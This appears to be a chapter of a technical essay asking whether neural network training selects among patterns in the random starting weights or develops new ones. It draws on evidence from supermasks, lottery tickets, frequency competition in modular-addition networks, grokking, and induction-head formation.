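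They may not be at the opposite extreme either. Woodworth and colleagues found in their experiments that the usual starting weights put image classifiers just outside the lazy regime. Smaller weights gave little or no further benefit and slowed training. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) notes that several settings, including the learning rate and the scale of the output layer, affect where a network falls between the two extremes. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum that depends on the relative sizes of the layers' starting weights. One layer of a large model might therefore change its features much more than another.

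The most precise theory covers the least realistic settings. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) names the two settings theorists have studied most, one in which the kernel stays fixed and another, called the mean-field regime, in which it changes during training. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives limits on how fast a transformer's error can fall as computation increases, but they are tight only for nearly lazy training, in which the kernel barely changes. If the kernel adapts to the task, the error could fall faster. A full theory would need an equation for how the kernel changes, which would be close to a theory of how features develop.

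Fine-tuning may be lazier than pretraining. GRPO changed Hoy and colleagues' model by only about 0.000016 per weight. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweighted features that pretraining had built, but doesn't prove it, because training is lazy only if the gradients also stay nearly the same.

A model's abilities are weaker evidence of feature learning than they may seem. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that in-context learning, which looks like a sign of rich features, doesn't require feature learning. To find out how a particular model acquired an ability, researchers would need to compare its features before and after training, as Chizat and colleagues did when they checked which images each neuron responded to.

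## Pruning random networks to find working ones

Researchers have made networks by drawing random weights and then choosing which connections to keep, without changing the weights. Some of these networks recognise images about as well as trained ones. They are the clearest candidates for a selectional explanation, because every surviving weight keeps its initial random value.

### Guessing whole networks

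The crudest method is guess-and-check. A program picks all of a network's weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and discards it unless it gets every example right.

Suppose the network is a single neuron with two inputs, which outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. If we draw the weights as one arrow and the inputs as another, the neuron outputs yes whenever the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. Let the correct weight arrow point at 0 degrees, and let the only training examples be at 80 and −80 degrees, where the correct output is yes. A random weight arrow gives the right output for both only if it points between −10 and 10 degrees, so the program keeps one random network in 18 on average. The weight arrows of the kept networks are off by an average of 5 degrees, and these networks classify about 97% of new examples correctly.

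Sorting alone can therefore produce networks that work on new examples. The program has the same role as Sober's examiner, and as with the stack of sieves, its earlier rejections don't affect what it draws next.

Guessing soon stops working as the number of weights grows. For example, a vector of 100 random weights almost never points within 45 degrees of a given target.

Random search is much more likely to succeed near the weights of a network that gradient descent has already trained. Qiu and colleagues succeeded with only 30 random changes per round, which suggests that useful changes are fairly common near pretrained weights. If a program made 30 randomly changed copies of a pretrained network and kept the best one, selection would explain which copy it kept, but pretraining would still explain most of what that copy could do.

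### Working networks without training

A single random network contains many smaller ones, each specified by a mask, which is a list of the connections to keep. Since each connection can be kept or removed, a network with 40 connections has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible subnetworks. If only one in a billion did a task well, there would still be about a thousand to find.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, trained networks, noted which weights ended up largest, and kept only those connections in the original, untrained network. With this mask, the untrained network classified nearly 40% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They called such masks supermasks. When they kept large weights only if they still had their initial sign, accuracy rose to about 79%.

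These masks carry information from a training run, but Zhou and colleagues also found masks without training the weights. They gave each connection a probability of being present and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. The table gives accuracy on new images for a plain three-layer network and three convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image.

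| Network and task | Mask from a training run | Learned mask | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, MNIST | 79.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Conv2, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Conv6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Depending on the settings, the learned masks kept between 11% and 93% of the connections. For the results in the table, the program multiplied all the weights in a layer by a common factor to make up for the missing connections. The weights therefore kept their signs and their relative sizes within each layer, but not their exact values.

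Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, applied the idea to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started with a Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights, and kept 30% of its random weights. The remaining 20.6 million classified 73.3% of new photographs correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%. In the best untrained version, all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. Accuracy was lower, at 68.0%, when the weights were drawn from a bell curve.

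Other results from these experiments look like selection from a pool. Masks worked best when they kept 30% to 70% of the connections, around where the number of possible masks is greatest. (There are 184,756 ways to keep ten connections out of 20, but only 190 ways to keep two.) Accuracy also rose when Ramanujan and colleagues widened the network without changing the number of connections kept, so that there were more candidates to choose from.

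### Gradients that choose instead of change

Gradient descent found these masks too. In the method of Ramanujan and colleagues, each connection has a score, s, and the network uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. After each batch of examples, the program updates every score:

s → s − αgzw

Here w is the connection's fixed weight, z is the signal from the earlier neuron, α sets the step size, and g is the rate at which the loss rises with the receiving neuron's input.

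Suppose g is 0.3, so the loss would fall if the receiving neuron's input were lower. Two connections each carry a signal of 2, with weights of −0.5 and 0.5. The negative weight lowers the neuron's input, so its score rises by 0.3α, while the score of the positive weight falls by the same amount. Ordinary gradient descent would use the same g and z to lower both weights by 0.6 times the learning rate.

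The same error signal can therefore lower the weights if they are free to move or, if they are fixed, promote connections whose weights are already low. A process that uses gradients is developmental only if the gradient changes the weights rather than just choosing among them.

The search still differs from testing each candidate and permanently rejecting those that fail. The program doesn't have to run the network with each rival mask, and a connection that drops out keeps its score and can return later. Ramanujan and colleagues showed that when one connection replaces another, the loss on the current batch falls, provided the change is small enough for the loss to be approximately linear.

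As with Anna's antibodies, selection among the parts explains a trait of the whole network, but it doesn't explain why any one weight is −0.5, because the random seed determines that value.

### How large the random network must be

In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved that a large enough random network contains a close copy of any given target network whose weights are not too large. The proof applies to networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

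The proof constructs each weight of the target from random weights. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.3. The random network probably contains a hidden neuron with an incoming weight near 0.6 and an outgoing weight near 0.5. If the mask removes its other incoming connections, the neuron contributes 0.5 × 0.6x = 0.3x when x is positive, and nothing when x is negative. A second neuron, with weights near −0.6 and −0.5, contributes 0.3x when x is negative. Two hidden neurons therefore replace one weight, and each layer of the target requires two layers of the random network.

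A target neuron with ten inputs needs 20 such hidden neurons. Suppose a random neuron has a 1 in 200 chance of being close enough for a particular place. A program that guessed all 20 at once would succeed about once in 10⁴⁶ tries. But if the network has 2,000 candidates for each place, or 40,000 altogether, the chance that it can fill every place is over 99.9%. As in Arthur's unordered lock, the search is feasible because each part can be right independently of the others, but here all the random draws happen at the start.

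In general, the random network must be twice as deep as the target. Its width only has to grow as some power of the target's size and the required precision, rather than exponentially. The mask keeps as many connections as the target has weights, up to a constant factor.

Malach and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient program can find the best mask for every set of data. So their proof that a good mask exists doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

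A mask that can remove only whole neurons is much weaker. For a network with one hidden layer, removing neurons achieves no more than training the output weights on fixed random features. Such a network may be unable to imitate even a single ReLU neuron unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Removing individual connections does better because it changes what the neurons respond to. A neuron with incoming weights of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.9 responds to a mixture of three inputs. If the mask removes the last two connections, the neuron responds only to the first. A supermask therefore selects among weights without changing them, but the neurons it leaves may respond to things that no neuron responded to at the start.

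### Resetting a pruned network

Before any of these results, Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, had combined pruning with ordinary training. Engineers already knew that they could remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy. But when they trained such a small network from new random weights, it usually did worse. Frankle and Carbin tried giving it back its old ones:

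1. Draw random weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the others to their saved values and return to step 2.

Seven rounds of pruning leave about 21% of the weights, and fifteen leave about 3.5%. On MNIST, a network with 21% of its weights reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. A network with 3.6% left did about as well as the full network. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new starting weights, the 21% network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss as it had with its original starting weights, and it was half a percentage point less accurate.

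Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that, trained alone, can match the whole network's accuracy in no more training steps. They called these subnetworks winning tickets.

The tickets seem to depend on the signs the seed gives their weights, rather than on the exact starting values. Zhou and colleagues reset all the surviving weights in a layer to the same magnitude, keeping only their original signs, and the tickets trained as well as before. With random signs they did worse. Applying the mask also acts partly as training, because most of the weights it sets to zero were already moving towards zero. When Zhou and colleagues instead zeroed the pruned weights that had moved away from zero, the networks did worse than when the weights to zero were chosen at random.

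A ticket still has to learn its mechanism during training. In the original training run, the weights that ended up in the ticket changed more than the others did. This is partly because the pruning rule favours weights that grew, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ticket was already trained. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-placed subset of the starting weights. Even if this is right, the explanation is half selectional and half developmental, since the subset still has to learn. They did not test the conjecture, and their procedure can't confirm it, because they removed the weights themselves, whereas in the muscle fibre, competition between synapses determines which are eliminated.

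### Tickets that appear after training starts

The procedure fails on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and reset it to its starting weights. After retraining, it reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the full network and 73.1% for a randomly pruned one.

They then reset the surviving weights to values from slightly later in the run, and the pruned networks matched the full ones. The reset point had to be about 0.8% of the way through training for a ResNet-20, 1.6% for a VGG-16, 3.5% for an Inception-v3 and 5.5% for the ResNet-50. Randomly pruned networks did not match at any reset point, so the choice of connections matters as well as the early training.

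To see what changes in this early period, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a pruned network on the same data in different random orders. They mixed the two final sets of weights in various proportions and called the network stable if the mixtures worked about as well as the originals. At the most extreme levels of pruning they examined, pruned networks matched the full network only when they were stable. The pruned ResNet-20 became stable after about 500 of 63,000 steps. Before that, training the same weights on the data in a different order could lead to quite different solutions.

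The same procedure fails with the weights from step 0 and succeeds with those from step 500, and the only difference between them is training. The simplest reading is that some tickets don't exist at initialization and have to develop for a short period before they can be selected.

Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, disagree. They trained a ResNet-20 on larger batches of examples, which makes each step less random, and found tickets that worked from the original starting weights. They conclude that failing to find a ticket doesn't show that none exists. Frankle and colleagues had similar success with a lower learning rate, though this reduced the full ResNet-20's accuracy from 91.7% to 88.8%.

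This correction is fair, but it also shows that whether a set of starting weights is a ticket depends partly on the training procedure, much as a gene's usefulness depends on its environment. With the usual small batches, the tickets that this method finds still appear only after some training. Some other mask might work from step 0, and the proof by Malach and colleagues suggests that one would if the network were large enough.

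Stronger evidence suggests that training creates the ticket. According to *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020), tickets succeed by relearning the solution that the full network had already found. Maene and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the loss whenever a pruned network's weights resembled those of earlier rounds. With the penalty, tickets did no better than networks with new random weights, which the penalty hardly affected. Rewarding resemblance to the earlier solutions instead produced tickets even with small batches, though they were not quite as good.

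So the mask partly records where the first training run went. Maene and colleagues infer that nobody could have found these tickets without first training the full network. If that is right, a ticket's success can't explain why the first run succeeded, because the ticket depends on that run.

### The starting weights as a pool of variants

These experiments bear on the proposal in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that gradient descent selects from a pool of patterns in the random starting weights. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, likewise describes training as a single round of selection on this pool, which cannot produce new variation on the patterns it has kept.

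Supermasks show that a random network can contain subnetworks that already work. But they are found with the weights frozen, so they don't show that ordinary training, which changes the weights, works the same way. The proof about large random networks is even less helpful, because a random network large enough to contain a string-closing circuit also contains circuits that reliably pick the wrong quote mark. The presence of the right circuit at the start therefore does little to explain why the trained network has it.

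The pool in a network of ordinary size may also be too small. Ramanujan and colleagues note that practical ImageNet networks have less spare capacity than those for easier tasks, and their best mask scored almost five points below the same network with trained weights. The masks that Zhou and colleagues took from training runs suggest the same. With the right connections removed, the starting weights classified most MNIST digits correctly but reached only about 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where trained weights reached up to 78%.

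Early resetting is the most direct evidence against the idea of a single round of selection. With ordinary small batches, the weights from step 500 seem to contain useful patterns that were missing at step 0, which should not happen if training only sorted what the seed supplied. The early steps change the weights in ways that make new subnetworks trainable, so training produces variation after the start.

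In the table, the unit is a whole network in the first row, a single weight in the second and fourth, and a hidden neuron in the third.

| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | One after another | Yes | No | No |
| Weights under a supermask | Yes | Yes | No | No new weights arise |
| Neurons under a supermask | Yes | Through their connections | Yes, by losing inputs | Each swap affects which others help |
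| Weights in a lottery ticket | Yes | Indirectly, through size | Yes, in each round of training | Yes, the survivors train again |

Erden attributes networks' tendency to lose old skills when they learn new ones to the single round of selection, in which the first task uses up the pool. Supermasks suggest instead that the old skill disappears because the weights change. A supermask leaves the random weights unchanged, so a program could find a second mask for a second task, save both, and recover the first skill exactly by switching back. Ordinary training can't do this because learning the second task overwrites weights that the first one needed, a change that selection from a fixed pool would not require.

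## Competing circuits in a network that learns modular addition

Ordinary training might still select among the patterns in a network's starting weights while it changes them. A small transformer that learns modular addition is a good test case, because researchers know what its circuit computes and can measure each part of it throughout training.

Modular addition is arithmetic on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, on which 100 + 20 is 7. They trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network grokked, meaning that it soon got every training sum right but failed on new sums until it had gone through the training data about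 10,000 times.

### Adding by turning

The network places the 113 numbers around circles. On a circle of frequency k, going from one number to the next means turning k/113 of the way round, which is about 45 degrees at frequency 14. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. To add a and b, it uses a rule from school trigonometry, with w = 2πk/113:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

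A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, eight steps turn 112/113 of a full circle, so an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too large scores about 1.4.

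The loss rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. Most of the network's 512 neurons respond mainly to a single frequency, which for 44 of them is frequency 14.

### Three phases of training

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could follow it before it visibly affected the network's performance on new sums. They measured the loss with only the circuit's five frequencies kept in the output (restricted loss), and the loss on training sums with those five removed (excluded loss). They also tracked the total size of the weights and how much a few frequencies dominated them.

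| Phase | Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, but restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while loss on new sums stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Loss on new sums dropped suddenly, the weights shrank and a few frequencies came to dominate |

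The rise in excluded loss means the network was relying less on memorised answers and more on the circuit, so the circuit was largely in place before accuracy on new sums improved. That accuracy rose suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

### Which frequencies survive

The network could have used any of 56 frequencies, counting k and 113 − k as one because they trace the same circle in opposite directions. None of them is inherently better at addition. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by 3 only relabels the clock. For example, 100 + 20 = 7 becomes 74 + 60 = 21, which is also correct. The same relabelling turns frequency 14 into frequency 42. If 14 survives and 15 does not, the reason must be the seed, the particular sums in the training data, or the other frequencies present.

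In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed that frequencies compete as species do for limited resources. They studied a simpler network, without attention, that added numbers modulo 59 and so could use 29 frequencies. All 29 began with roughly similar strengths in the random starting weights, but usually only three to five survived training.

Researchers trained 50 networks for each of ten sets of starting values for the numbers, varying the other weights and the data. Frequencies that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and how often a frequency survived. Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps also did better. A simple classifier that used both measures was right 83.8% of the time. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is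 right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier adds little unless the researchers gave it equal numbers of frequencies that survived and frequencies that didn't.

The interventions are better evidence. When Ding and colleagues made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it nearly always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. When they started with two strong frequencies and almost none of the others, the stronger of the two always survived, but the other sometimes died out while a frequency that had started near zero grew.

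More frequencies survived when each number was represented by a longer list of weights, as one would expect if space were the limited resource. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise.

Frequencies also depend on one another. A trained network failed with only one circle left, still had a high loss with two, and had almost no loss with three. When Ding and colleagues started a network with only the strongest frequency from an earlier run, it developed others and ended with four. Two frequencies were enough by themselves if they had been the strongest in an earlier run, but not if they were chosen at random.

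To describe these interactions, they first tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. These had so many adjustable terms that small errors soon ruined the predictions. A simpler equation followed the first 1,000 steps well:

dx/dt = Ax + b

Here x lists the strengths of the frequencies, A gives each frequency's effect on the growth of every other, and b is a constant contribution to the growth of each. Most of the entries in A could be zero. Of the remaining pairs of frequencies, some helped each other and others competed.

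Unlike an extinct species, a frequency that falls to zero can be revived by b in this equation, and this happened in the experiments. But a good fit to the curves doesn't show that one frequency caused another to decline. Researchers could test that by deleting a likely survivor before training and seeing which frequency takes its place.

### Head starts without rivalry

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied individual neurons in a two-layer network with 512 neurons. They trained it on addition modulo 23, which has 11 frequencies. Each neuron began training with a mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with one.

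For any frequency, a neuron's incoming weights form a wave around the circle of residues, and so do its outgoing weights. The two waves work together only when they are aligned, meaning that the outgoing wave's phase is twice the incoming wave's. Training shifts both waves until they are aligned. A frequency grows faster when its waves are better aligned, so the frequency that comes to dominate each neuron is one that started out large, well aligned, or both.

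He and colleagues derived equations for this growth in networks with small starting weights and a simplified kind of neuron. For a frequency whose waves are already aligned, they reduce to roughly

dβ/dt = 2pβ²

where β is the size of the outgoing wave and p is the number of hours on the clock. The percentage growth rate therefore rises with size. Suppose two frequencies start at 1 and 1.1, in some small unit. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, to 110, the smaller has grown only tenfold, to 10.

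At this stage neither frequency appears in the other's equation, so deleting the larger one would not have helped the smaller. He and colleagues call this process competition, but by Garson's standard it isn't selection, just as the separate growth of Saxe's modes wasn't. The frequencies probably begin to compete later, when the leading one has removed most of the error and little is left to keep the others from shrinking under weight decay. He and colleagues found that weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies from each neuron.

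Even after this pruning, the network as a whole can keep every frequency. All 11 survived, each in its own group of neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise reports that the surviving frequencies are spread almost evenly over the neurons. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention keep every available frequency, while one-layer transformers keep far fewer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules and finds that one of them makes a network spread its reliance over more frequencies.

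A neuron does not always settle on one frequency. Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a ReLU neuron trained alone without weight decay can stop responding to any input or memorise just one sum. In the examples Memana constructed, the neuron's weights end up divided equally among all the frequencies.

When some frequencies are more useful than others, usefulness can determine the order in which the network learns them. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the network received each number as a pattern made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last.

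### Clock and pizza

Networks with the same circles can also use them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named two methods in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The clock method adds the two numbers' angles, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre towards 2. The network can therefore read the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

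The pizza method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. No two numbers are exactly opposite on the clock of 59 used in the experiments, but nearly opposite pairs cause errors. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three. It reached 100% with three more circles, on which those pairs are close together.

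Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the three main circles grew from favourable starting weights, that the others formed later to correct the main circles' errors, and that weight decay then weakened the later circles. If so, the circles that training kept early on influenced which ones arose later, as in cumulative selection.

Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm depends mainly on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied attention from fixed, which treats every input alike, to normal. Networks closer to fixed attention learned pizzas and those closer to normal attention learned clocks, though wider networks had to be closer to normal to learn clocks. Some networks may combine the two, and about two thirds of the one-layer transformers didn't form clean circles. The study compared finished networks, so it doesn't show a clock displacing a pizza during training.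 The results look more like development than selection, with the same beginnings growing into different forms under different conditions.

### Memorising and generalising circuits

The case for selection is stronger for whole circuits. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a memorising circuit, which stores the answers to the training sums, competes with a generalising circuit, which works on any sum. Once both get the training sums right, the network can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights. Together, these pressures favour the more efficient circuit, which produces the same confidence with smaller weights. In this account, grokking is delayed because the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

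Whether the less efficient circuit disappears depends on how each circuit's strength relates to its weights. Suppose the circuits must supply a total strength of 1, with g from the generalising circuit and m from the memorising one, and that at equal strength the memorising circuit incurs twice the weight penalty. If each strength is a single weight, the penalty is g² + 2m², which is lowest when g is 2/3 and m is 1/3, so both circuits remain. If each strength is the product of two equal weights, the penalty is proportional to g + 2m, which is lowest when g is 1 and m is 0, so only the generalising circuit remains. Varma and colleagues proved that both outcomes can occur in a simple model.

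A memorising circuit has to store every new training sum, whereas a generalising circuit handles new sums at no extra cost. If memorising cost 0.1 units per sum and generalising cost 120 units in total, memorising would be cheaper below 1,200 sums and generalising above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. They tested four predictions, mainly on a one-layer transformer and a clock of 113:

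- Memorising should become less efficient as the dataset grows, and generalising should not. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, did need larger weights for the same confidence when there were more sums. Networks that relied on the generalising circuit did not.
- A network that has grokked should lose the ability if training continues on too few sums. Its accuracy on new sums fell from near perfect to near zero once the dataset was below a certain size. They named this ungrokking.
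- The strength of weight decay should not affect accuracy after ungrokking, because it penalises both circuits. The results for different strengths almost coincided.
- Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy. At least six of 200 runs did, including one that reached 83%. This is weaker support, since the theory also allowed one circuit to win outright.

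Ungrokking is the most telling result. The generalising circuit still gives the right answer to every remaining training sum, but it declines because a memorising circuit can do the same with smaller weights. A working synapse on a muscle fibre disappears in a similar way, because of a competing synapse. But training probably has to build much of the memorising circuit after the dataset shrinks, so the competing circuit is largely a product of development.

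The main difficulty for this theory is that some networks grok without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues, who explain grokking as a move from lazy to rich training, found examples, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports more on modular arithmetic, in networks whose weights grew during training. Weight growth alone does not contradict the theory, which compares two circuits at the same level of confidence, not the start of training with the end. The absence of weight decay is harder to explain, as Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged. They suggested that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits to some extent.

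Newer results from networks trained with weight decay fit the theory well. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) tests a rival idea, that networks generalise when small changes to their weights hardly affect the loss. Runs with weight decay generalised 99% of the time. Runs optimised only for such flatness reached the flattest solutions of all, but none generalised. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures a data threshold in much smaller networks and gives the critical dataset size as the likely explanation.

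### Two questions about frequency 14

The table applies the four tests. The unit is one frequency in the first two rows and one circuit in the last.

| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in one neuron, early in training | Yes, but not yet rivals | Nothing kept over a rival | Yes, in size and alignment | Growth builds on earlier growth |
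| Frequencies in a network with limited room | Yes | Yes, though a head start helps decide which | Yes, in size and alignment | Yes, survivors affect which others grow |
| Memorising and generalising circuits | Yes, once both have formed | Yes, by efficiency | Yes | Each step starts from the last |

In the second row, the frequencies share limited space and a limited amount of error to remove. Training keeps a frequency because it helps reduce the loss, but it may keep frequency 14 instead of 15 only because the random seed made 14 larger or better aligned.

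Selection therefore largely explains why frequency 14 survived in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. It was one of 56 candidates, the network had room for only a few, and frequency 14 probably began with an advantage. Judging by the experiments of Ding and colleagues, strengthening frequency 15 and weakening 14 before training would probably have led the network to keep 15 instead.

The presence of frequency 14 in the starting weights explains very little about how its circuit came to compute addition. Any list of 113 random numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 waves, so frequency 14 was bound to be there. The starting weights had no group of 44 neurons that combined the waves of this frequency correctly and no output weights that turned the result into an answer, so training had to produce both.

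*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not produce waves just because waves can do modular addition. To explain why they emerge, it looks to the training data, which determine the largest terms of the gradient and, through them, which waves grow.

Ding and colleagues came close to separating the two questions when they froze the random numbers that represented each input and trained only the later layers. If each of the 59 inputs had at least 59 random numbers, every circle was already there for the later layers to extract, though those layers still had to learn how to add. These networks did much better on new sums than networks with slightly fewer numbers per input.

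## Attention heads that form in stages

Frequencies in the modular addition network competed for limited room. An induction head, by contrast, depends on another head. It is an attention head that continues repeated sequences, and it works only with a second head in an earlier layer. Training has to produce both, although neither is much use alone.

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley", split into the tokens "Mrs", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mrs" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "D" contains the information that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer attends to the position of "D" because it follows "Mrs", and makes "D" a more likely next token. The two heads then make "urs" and "ley" more likely in the same way. They can do this for any tokens,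 including in sequences that never occurred in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means that a model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times the probability when it had the longer context. Induction heads appeared in the same period. The models also got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier, as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. One-layer models acquired neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

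The timing could have another cause, such as models learning to combine layers in general. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could look up a token partly by the token before it, which does the previous-token head's job. One-layer models then did learn in context, and deeper models began to do so sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also takes its causal evidence from attention-only models.

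### Three parts that grow together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on a matching task to find out what has to form before an induction head can. Each example showed two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed from example to example, so memorising them didn't help. The network first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. Its accuracy later rose abruptly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

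The researchers then "clamped" parts of the circuit, holding them at their correct values from the start of training while the rest learned. They found three interacting parts. The first layer copies information forward by one position, the induction head finds the match, and the same head copies the label it finds to the output. When the network had only the matching or only the copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Supplying the whole first layer shortened the abrupt transition from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000.

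A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let the circuit's strength be the product abc of three numbers, with a target value of 1, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². With very small steps, a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because changing a barely changes the product while b and c are small. The table gives the time until the product reaches one half.

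| Clamped at 1 | Left to learn | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a, b and c | 9.1 |
| c | a and b | 2.3 |
| b and c | a | 0.6 |

So no part has to be finished before the others begin to form. Each grows slowly at first, and its growth speeds up the others, without any competing mechanism having to disappear. The same was true of the network where changing w₂ became useful only after w₁ had moved.

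Singh and colleagues suggest that the eight heads in the second layer were racing to reduce the loss. The strongest could solve 98% of examples by itself, but the other seven remained in the finished network and together could do the same. The second head to emerge was among the slowest when trained alone, so the strongest head may have helped it emerge.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages without deciding in advance what each would contain. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights and estimated its local learning coefficient throughout. The coefficient is lower when more settings of the weights work about equally well. For example, if the loss is w² for a single weight w, the weight can move only 0.01 from zero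 before the loss reaches 0.0001, and the coefficient is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the weight can move 0.1, and the coefficient is ¼. The researchers placed the stage boundaries at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then checked what had changed in the model.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Uses position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
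| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No major change found |

Some of these stages seem to prepare for later ones. A head can't reliably find the previous token without information about position. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to share internal channels, before the circuit had any measurable effect on attention or output.

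But order alone doesn't show that one stage enables the next. Saxe's modes appear one after another, strongest first, without affecting each other. To show that the first stage helped induction heads form, researchers would have to prevent that stage and see whether the heads still formed. The word "drives" in the paper's title calls for the same caution, because the experiments show only that the coefficient and the model's structure change together. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work.

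They found similar stages with other random seeds, but don't claim that every transformer goes through them. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. It first learned to give the best answer possible without the context, then learned to use the context, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

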